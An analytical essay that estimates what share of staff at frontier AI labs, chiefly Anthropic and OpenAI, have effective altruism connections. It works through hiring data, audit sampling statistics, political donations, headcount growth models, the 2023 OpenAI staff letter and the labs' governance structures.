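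The figures fit many explanations other than effective altruists gathering at Anthropic. SignalFire's researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, expected some of the movement because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic offered researchers more autonomy and flexible working, and that software developers liked its models. She also thinks its commitment to safety attracted some people.

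A career profile doesn't show which of these motives someone had. When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. His reasons are public because he stated them, and they concern safety rather than EA. A colleague who moved for the money would have the same two employers on her profile. Even if eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who went back, that ratio wouldn't show how many of them had EA ties.

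More recent data give another reason for caution. Fortune (2026) reported in August, using figures from the data firm Zeki, that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta is not known for employing effective altruists, yet it attracted nearly as many of these people as Anthropic did.

Searching the same databases for past employers instead of destinations would be more informative. SignalFire could presumably count how many people at each lab have worked at GiveWell, but no such count seems to be public. It would miss people whose tie is a grant, a pledge or several years of running a student group, unless they had added it to their profiles.

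### Two moves from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith are the clearest documented examples of people who worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), EA's largest funder, and later joined a frontier lab. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025) in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*.

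Carlsmith led the Open Philanthropy team that investigated how soon transformative AI might arrive, how quickly it might develop, how much it might change and how badly it might go. The funder used this research to decide which causes to prioritise. He also worked on an early project there about cage-free egg campaigns, so his connection to EA went beyond AI. He left at the end of October 2025 and was due to start at Anthropic about two weeks later.

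Both men would count as EA-connected under almost any definition, but their moves don't help to estimate the share of Anthropic's staff with EA connections. Two people out of 5,300 is 0.04%, which is too low to be plausible. Outsiders would know about these two whether Anthropic employed 20 other people with similar histories or 500.

The moves are well known for reasons that don't apply to most hires. Karnofsky's made the news because he is married to the company's president. Mathews and Goldman also mention that Anthropic had recently hired Niki Parmar, who helped invent the Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. They report no EA tie for her, and their headline is about Karnofsky. Carlsmith announced his move on his blog. If an engineer who had spent two years at GiveWell joined Anthropic, probably no one would write about it.

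As a result, a list of famous cases will miss most of the EA-connected staff. People who generalize from those cases may also greatly overestimate how common EA connections are, because they remember the philanthropist who joined Anthropic and have no list of the database engineers who came from Oracle.

To estimate what share of Anthropic's staff have effective altruism connections, one has to start with a list of Anthropic's staff. Tracking everyone who left Open Philanthropy would only show what share of the funder's former staff went to Anthropic.

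### How to audit a safety team

A sound audit would begin with a dated list of everyone on a lab's safety and policy teams. Job titles aren't enough to identify these people. Karnofsky, for example, has the same title as engineers in other departments. The auditors would need to combine profiles, papers and team pages, or persuade the lab to supply the names. The task is manageable. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

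Next, the auditors would draw a random sample, so that an obscure policy analyst is as likely to be chosen as a famous philosopher. Looking up people they had already heard of would be easier, but it would repeat the problem with Karnofsky and Carlsmith.

They would also have to decide what counts as a tie before looking anyone up, or they might adjust the rules to get the answer they expected. For example, the 2018 workshop list gives Jan Leike's affiliations as DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. Many effective altruists admired the institute's work, but whether an affiliation with it is an EA tie or only an AI safety tie is a matter of judgement. AI Watch's labels wouldn't settle questions like this. The database labels the Survival and Flourishing Fund "effective altruism" and the AI start-up Encultured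 AI "AI safety", but gives the Center for Space Governance no label.

The best solution is to record each kind of tie separately, so that a reader who thinks grants shouldn't count can subtract the people whose only tie is a grant. The rules should also cover short internships, unpaid advisory roles and jobs, such as accounting, that require no interest in the movement.

Two people should then code the whole sample without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they look up 150 staff and get these results:

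| | Coder B finds a tie | Coder B finds no tie |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A finds a tie | 27 | 5 |
| Coder A finds no tie | 4 | 114 |

They agree about 141 of the 150, or 94%. That sounds better than it is, because most staff have no tie and two careless coders would often agree by luck. If each had assigned ties at random, at the same rates as in the table, they would have agreed about 67% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

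κ = (0.94 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.82

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.82 is good. The coders would discuss the nine disputed people, perhaps with a third person to break ties. If they decided that three of the nine had an EA tie, the total would be 30 out of 150, or 20%. They should also publish the number of disputes, since the share could have been from 18% to 24% depending on how they resolved them.

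Another random sample of 150 would include different people and give a slightly different share. With *o* as the observed share, *n* as the sample size and *z* set to 1.96 for a 95% range, a common formula for the uncertainty (the Wilson interval) is

(o + z²/2n ± z·√(o(1 − o)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 30 out of 150, this gives a range of roughly 14% to 27%. That is wide, but much narrower than the range of current guesses about Anthropic.

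The formula assumes the sample is a small part of the group. If the lab had only 300 safety and policy staff, the auditors would have checked half of them, and the range would shrink to about 16% to 25%. Checking all 300 would remove the sampling error.

A larger sample would not correct for incomplete records. If public sources reveal a tie for only 80% of the staff who have one, and there are no false positives, an observed share of 20% implies a true share of 25%, and the range of 14% to 27% becomes 18% to 34%. The auditors could estimate the detection rate by asking some of the sampled staff, in confidence, whether the coders had missed anything. Staff who would rather hide their ties may be less willing to answer, so the estimated detection rate would probably be too high.

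Comparing labs would require a sample from each, coded under the same rules. If 30 of 150 people at Anthropic had a tie and 15 of 150 at OpenAI did, the difference would be ten percentage points, with a 95% range of about two to 18. The auditors could be fairly confident that Anthropic's share was larger, but not that it was twice as large. At Meta or xAI, where ties may be much rarer, a sample of 150 might contain only one or two, or none. Finding none would make a true share above about 2.5% unlikely.

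### Whose names to publish

An audit can report a share without naming anyone. Any names it gives as examples should belong to people whose ties are already public, such as Karnofsky, who helped found the funder, or Carlsmith, who wrote about his time there. An employee who once mentioned an EA fellowship on an old student page hasn't chosen that kind of publicity. Putting the fellowship in a searchable list next to her employer's name would bring her far more attention than the page did, and some of it could be hostile.

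Results for small teams could also identify individuals. If a report stated that all three members of a policy team had EA ties, anyone with the staff directory could work out who they were. The auditors could avoid this by combining small teams' results before publishing them.

Because AI Watch publishes names, it has an informal policy of honouring a removal request if the person has a reasonable justification and the information isn't easy to find elsewhere. The policy is considerate, but it means some records may disappear for reasons an auditor can't see.

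### Political donations

Political donations are one of the few kinds of giving that public records already link to the donor's employer. US federal campaigns must report the name, occupation and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle. Transformer's figure of $401,250 from Anthropic employees comes from these filings. The money went to campaigns supporting Bores, Wiener, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Valerie Foushee, a member of Congress from North Carolina.

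The total doesn't show how many employees gave. The legal limit is $7,000 per candidate across a primary and a general election, so if all the money went directly to the candidates, as few as 15 people could have supplied it by giving the maximum to all four. If the average donor gave $500, there were about 800 donors. In a company of 3,000, 15 donors would be 0.5% of the staff and 800 would be 27%.

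Even an exact number of donors would be a poor measure of EA ties, because these candidates appeal to people who want stricter rules for AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, including Bores and Foushee. An employee who agreed with the company's politics or feared what AI might do would have reason to donate even with no interest in EA.

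Some of the donors probably are effective altruists. In an EA Forum thread that Transformer describes, one safety researcher wrote that he had given $129,000 to Bores, Wiener and similar political causes, more than he had earned that year. But the evidence of his tie to the movement is that he discussed his giving on its forum, which a campaign filing would not show.

The filings also cover labs unevenly. US law bars foreign citizens from making political donations unless they are permanent residents, which excludes researchers on temporary visas and many of Google DeepMind's staff in London. Donors from DeepMind or Meta's AI lab may also list only the parent company as their employer, which makes them hard to distinguish from its other employees, such as advertising sales staff.

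## How the share changed as the labs grew after 2022

An audit would give the share of staff with EA ties on a single date. At Anthropic that share has probably fallen a lot since 2022, because many of the first employees came from the movement and the company has since hired thousands more people. The size of the drop depends almost entirely on how many of those later hires have EA ties, and there is very little evidence about them.

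### Headcounts and tenure

Anthropic has more than a hundred times as many staff as in early 2022. OpenAI started larger and has grown less in proportion.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | about 40 | – |
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| November 2024 | about 950 | – |
| November 2025 | over 2,000 | – |
| March 2026 | – | about 4,500 |
| May 2026 | about 3,000 | – |
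| November 2026 | 5,300 | – |

Anthropic gave the 2022 figure when it announced a funding round. The 2023 figures for both companies come from The Information. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Dario Amodei, as cited by Contrary Research, and from The Information's organisation chart. The figure of 3,000 comes from Palazzolo's version of that chart, and the figure of 5,300 comes from Pollard. The 2026 figure for OpenAI comes from the Financial Times, as cited by Fortune (2026). The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 staff by the end of the year. There seems to be no public headcount for Anthropic in 2021, when seven former OpenAI employees founded it.

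Other published numbers don't fit this series. Contrary Research also gives Anthropic 1,097 employees in 2025, up 471% from 2022, which implies about 190 people in 2022. That is hard to reconcile with 40 in April 2022 and 85 at the start of 2023. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) puts the company at roughly 5,000 people when it filed confidentially on 1 June to go public, only weeks after the figure of 3,000. At least one of those two figures must be wrong or out of date.

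There seems to be no comparable series for Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab or xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises a March 2026 column by Parmy Olson, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI together had a little over 11,000 staff. Subtracting 4,500 for OpenAI and somewhat under 3,000 for Anthropic leaves roughly 4,000 for Google DeepMind and xAI combined.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that he inferred this from the company's age and rapid growth, and that Anthropic has not disclosed a figure. The headcounts support his estimate. If nobody had left, the median employee would have joined when the company had 2,650 people, half its current staff. Assuming steady hiring between the known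 dates, Anthropic passed that number about eight months before its flotation if it had 3,000 staff in May, and about eleven months before if it already had 5,000 in June. Departures would shorten the median a little, because new hires replace those who leave.

Much of the testimony about Anthropic's culture therefore dates from before most of its current staff joined. The employee who called it "vastly more EA-flavored" than other large companies wrote that in March 2025, when Anthropic had roughly a fifth as many people as it does now.

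### How growth changes the share

Today's share has three parts: the connected early staff who stayed, the connected people among later hires, and everyone. With *K* for the connected early staff still there, *L* for the later hires still there, *q* for the share of those hires who are connected, and *H* for the whole headcount, the share *p* is

p = (K + q·L) / H

Suppose a lab of 100 people, 40 of them connected, grows to 5,300 and nobody leaves. It then has 5,200 later hires, and the result depends on *q*:

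| Later hires who are connected | Connected later hires | All connected staff | Share of 5,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52 | 92 | 1.7% |
| 5% | 260 | 300 | 5.7% |
| 15% | 780 | 820 | 15.5% |
| 40% | 2,080 | 2,120 | 40% |

If 5% of new hires have effective altruism connections, the number of connected staff rises from 40 to 300 while their share falls from 40% to 5.7%. Early employees could therefore have more colleagues from the movement than ever before, even though a new employee might have met hardly any of them.

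The original 40 add less than one percentage point to the final share. Even if all of the first 100 employees had been connected, the share would be only 6.8% instead of 5.7%. More reporting on Anthropic's early days, which already get most of the attention, would therefore barely improve an estimate of today's share. That share depends mostly on the rate among later hires, which nobody has measured.

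It has probably not been constant either. The next table uses Anthropic's approximate headcounts with invented rates that fall as the company grows, again assuming that nobody leaves.

| Headcount reached | New staff since the row above | New staff who are connected | Connected staff in total | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (early 2023) | 100 | 40% | 40 | 40% |
| 300 (December 2023) | 200 | 25% | 90 | 30% |
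| 950 (November 2024) | 650 | 16% | 194 | 20% |
| 2,000 (November 2025) | 1,050 | 8% | 278 | 14% |
| 5,300 (November 2026) | 3,300 | 4% | 410 | 7.7% |

The last row affects the final share most, because 62% of the staff joined in the final year. If 8% of that year's new staff were connected instead of 4%, the final share would be 10.2%. With that rate still at 4%, doubling the rate among the first 100 people from 40% to 80% would raise the final share to only 8.5%.

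The movement's small size also limits what share of recent hires could be active members. If 15% of Anthropic's 3,300 newest staff were active effective altruists, the company would have hired about 500 of them in a year, or 5% to 8% of all those in the world, which is very hard to believe.

Early staff could affect the share of employees with EA ties more at OpenAI than at Anthropic. If all 375 people OpenAI employed in February 2023 had stayed, they would have made up about 8% of its 4,500 staff in March 2026. The 85 people who worked at Anthropic at the start of 2023 can be at most 1.6% of its staff now. But no estimate exists of how many of OpenAI's 375 had EA ties.

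### Where the later hires come from

Job advertisements give some indication of who the newest staff are. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related jobs had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales openings were outside the United States, mostly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. There is no reason to expect effective altruism to be more common among the labs' sales staff than among sales staff at other companies.

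Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none, so these percentages are not shares of the people who joined. They found 27 openings at xAI for work on human data, such as labelling it for training. Google DeepMind advertises few sales jobs because Google's existing sales organisation sells its models. Sales hiring should therefore dilute DeepMind's share less than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, if one counts only each lab's own staff.

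*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, found that junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes figures from the full report, in which junior people fell from 27% of new technical hires to 9%. This makes it harder for a student who has just finished running a university EA group to join, since they would normally apply for a junior job. But experienced applicants have had more time to form EA connections, such as by receiving a grant or working at an EA charity for two years. When Amodei described the company's recruits in 2024, he mentioned senior people from top companies and "theoretical physicists who learn fast".

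Growth in the sales force may have only slightly reduced the share of staff with effective altruism connections. A Chinese report on the same study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), gives the technical teams' share of the workforce as 56%, down from 61%. If 10% of technical staff and 3% of other staff were connected, that shift would lower the company's overall share only from 7.3% to 6.9%. A large fall would also require a lower rate among the new engineers.

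### Safety and policy teams

Safety teams are small enough that a few dozen people can change their make-up. Olson called her count a "rough estimate". According to Mentat's summary, she found about 373 people working full-time on safety at the four labs, or 3.4% of their staff. OpenAI had about 200 and xAI two or three. If those figures come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them, which seems low for two labs known for their safety research.

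The definition of "safety" may explain this. Mentat points out that Olson left the term undefined, although alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. A count of full-time staff also misses engineers who spend part of their week on safety, so a lab that spreads the work across all its staff could look worse than one with a separate safety department.

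Even so, the count helps set an upper limit on how much safety teams can contribute to the company-wide share. If all 373 people had EA ties, they would add only 3.4 percentage points to the four labs' combined share. If all of the remaining 170 worked at Anthropic and had ties, they would make up less than 6% of a staff of 3,000. Under Olson's definition, a 10% share at Anthropic would require many people with ties outside safety.

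The same growth calculation applies to these teams, but early staff make up more of the total. Suppose a safety and policy department grew from 30 people to 300, that 20 of the original 30 were connected, and that nobody left. The connected share would fall from 67% to 34% if 30% of the later hires were connected, and to 16% if 10% were. The original 20 account for almost seven percentage points of either result, compared with less than one point in the company of 5,300.

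Labs probably recruit for new functions by different routes. Safeguards teams, which detect and block misuse, can recruit from the trust-and-safety departments of social media companies. Government relations staff often come from legislatures, agencies and lobbying firms. Security specialists, who protect a lab's models from theft, are not counted as safety or policy staff here, though a looser count could include them. They often come from technology companies or intelligence agencies. Anthropic needed such skills early. Vendrov remembers an FBI agent telling a staff meeting about foreign hackers when the company was still small.

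Biosecurity is the most likely exception. Open Philanthropy funded the field for years, so there is a fair chance that an experienced specialist has received one of its grants. All of this is inference from the nature of the jobs, since no lab seems to have published where these teams' members worked before.

The overall share could depend as much on the mix of functions as on the rate within each one. A hypothetical department has 100 people in alignment and interpretability, 30 in biosecurity and 170 in safeguards and government relations. If 40% of each of the first two groups and 10% of the third have effective altruism connections, the department's share is 23%. Hiring another 100 safeguards staff at the same 10% would lower it to about 20%, even if nobody left. Someone who counted only the alignment researchers would get 40% both times and miss the drop.

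### What slows the fall and what speeds it

Anthropic sent recruiters to an EA conference in February 2026. Hiring people with EA connections slows the decline in their share of staff, but even 30 hires from one conference would have raised that share among the 3,300 newest staff by less than one percentage point.

In SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*, an Anthropic employee says that interviewers must complete training that shows they deeply understand the company's culture and values. Such interviews presumably favour applicants who worry about what AI might do, some of whom are effective altruists, though many more are not. Interviewers need only 30 days' tenure, so some of the people judging whether an applicant fits the culture may have joined just a month earlier.

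Connected staff might also stay longer than their colleagues, but the difference would have to be large to change the share much. Suppose 10% of the people a lab hires are connected, and 90% of the connected hires stay, compared with 80% of the others. Connected staff would then be 11.1% of those who remain.

They might equally leave sooner if they joined for the mission and came to doubt it, since they would have more to be disappointed about than colleagues who came for the salary. Vendrov, who had agreed to pledge two-thirds of his equity, recalls losing motivation within weeks of joining because he couldn't see how Anthropic's alignment research would scale up and the company had already made most of the decisions he had hoped to influence.

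Many safety staff left OpenAI in 2024. *Senior Safety Researchers Departing AI Labs* (2026) lists Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever among them. OpenAI also broke up Superalignment, the team Leike co-led, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The list covers people who left amid disagreements about safety, whether or not they had ties to EA, so it doesn't show how many effective altruists left.

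Leike's move to Anthropic also shows that when connected staff change labs, the share can fall at one lab and rise at another. If 20 connected people leave a lab where 100 of 1,000 staff are connected, its share drops from 10% to 8.2%. If they all join a lab where 100 of 500 are connected, its share rises from 20% to 23%. The gap between the two labs grows by almost five points, although the number of connected people in the industry stays the same.

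Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety in September, the best-known resignation of 2026. One departure from a company of thousands has no visible effect on the share, but the dispute behind it could affect recruitment. Nolan reports that some prominent figures in AI safety now see Anthropic as a threat, and Steven Adler told her that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". People who believe that are unlikely to apply. If the dispute cut the share of people with effective altruism connections among a year's 3,300 new staff from 8% to 4%, Anthropic would have 132 fewer connected employees, far more than are known to have resigned in protest.

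### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

By the end of 20 November 2023, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the letter demanding that the board resign and bring back Sam Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The other 23 made up 3% of the staff. That figure is not a reliable upper limit on the share of staff who were effective altruists, even though much of the press treated the affair as a fight over EA.

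The staff had strong reasons to sign the letter whatever they thought of EA. Fortune (2023) reported that a tender offer, in which employees could sell shares for cash, was under way and due to close in early December. They could lose that money if the company fell apart. Signing also seemed fairly safe, because the signatories told the board that Microsoft had jobs for everyone at OpenAI (letter quoted in SBS, *OpenAI is in crisis*). Fortune's writer understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter.

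Staff also faced pressure to sign, because each new signature made the missing names more conspicuous. Fortune counted more than 500 signatures while the petition was still circulating. At least one signer, Sutskever, had not been on Altman's side from the start.

If connected staff signed almost as readily as everyone else, the total is of little use for estimating how many there were. Suppose 95% of them signed, along with 97% of the others. About 745 people would have signed if 10% of the staff were connected, and about 742 if 30% were. The letter implies a low ceiling only if many connected staff refused to sign. If half of them refused and everyone else signed, the 23 missing signatures would imply 46 connected people, or 6% of the staff. Some of the 23 may have been on leave.

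The letter is good evidence only that very few employees were willing to openly side with the board. It is also old, and at least 83% of the people who worked at OpenAI in March 2026 had joined after it was signed.

### Why influence may fall less than the share

Early employees tend to hold the senior posts and the cheapest stock. At the lab where 5.7% of staff are connected, the first 100 employees might hold half of the 100 most senior posts and 40% of staff-owned stock. If connected people had a proportional share of the posts and stock held by both early and later employees, they would hold 22 or 23 of the senior posts and 19% of the stock.

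There is some evidence that Anthropic is like this. Kedrosky argues, without giving figures, that newer hires may hold stock at much higher prices than earlier ones. People who joined before 2025 may account for most of the value that staff have pledged to charity. Transformer expects EA to have an "outsized influence" on where employees' donations go.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said of his colleagues' fear that AI could cause human extinction that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). Fear of AI is not itself a connection to effective altruism, and Marks doesn't explain the pattern. Senior staff may be more worried because they joined when the company was mostly safety researchers, or because they know more about its models.

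The formal power of Anthropic's founders doesn't depend on headcount. The flotation prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 gives a company owned by the seven co-founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. The co-founders are about 0.1% of the staff, and at least two of them, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have signed the 10% Pledge. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, some of whose members have led EA organisations, can elect most of the directors, and its members aren't counted as staff. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run the company largely through their share for as long as enough of them stay.

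He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get their own class of stock, which carries votes on limited matters. In a dispute with the trust, the views of the thousands of recent hires could affect the outcome, so the share of all staff with EA ties might matter as much as the share of leaders with them.

Staff with EA connections who hold power don't necessarily use it on the movement's behalf. Some early staff have dropped the EA label, and some of them may have changed their minds too. A high share of connected staff doesn't guarantee a particular strategy either. Vendrov recalls that in November 2022, when the share was presumably near its peak, the company was already pursuing uses such as automated customer support to earn money for bigger models. He found this disappointing, but effective altruists may well have been among the people who chose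 it.

The influence of staff with effective altruism connections can also fall faster than their share of the workforce. When Leike left OpenAI, the proportion of its staff working on safety hardly changed, but the company lost one of the two leaders of its most ambitious safety project. Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have final control of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI respectively, so even a large group of connected staff there would have much less formal power than Anthropic's founders.
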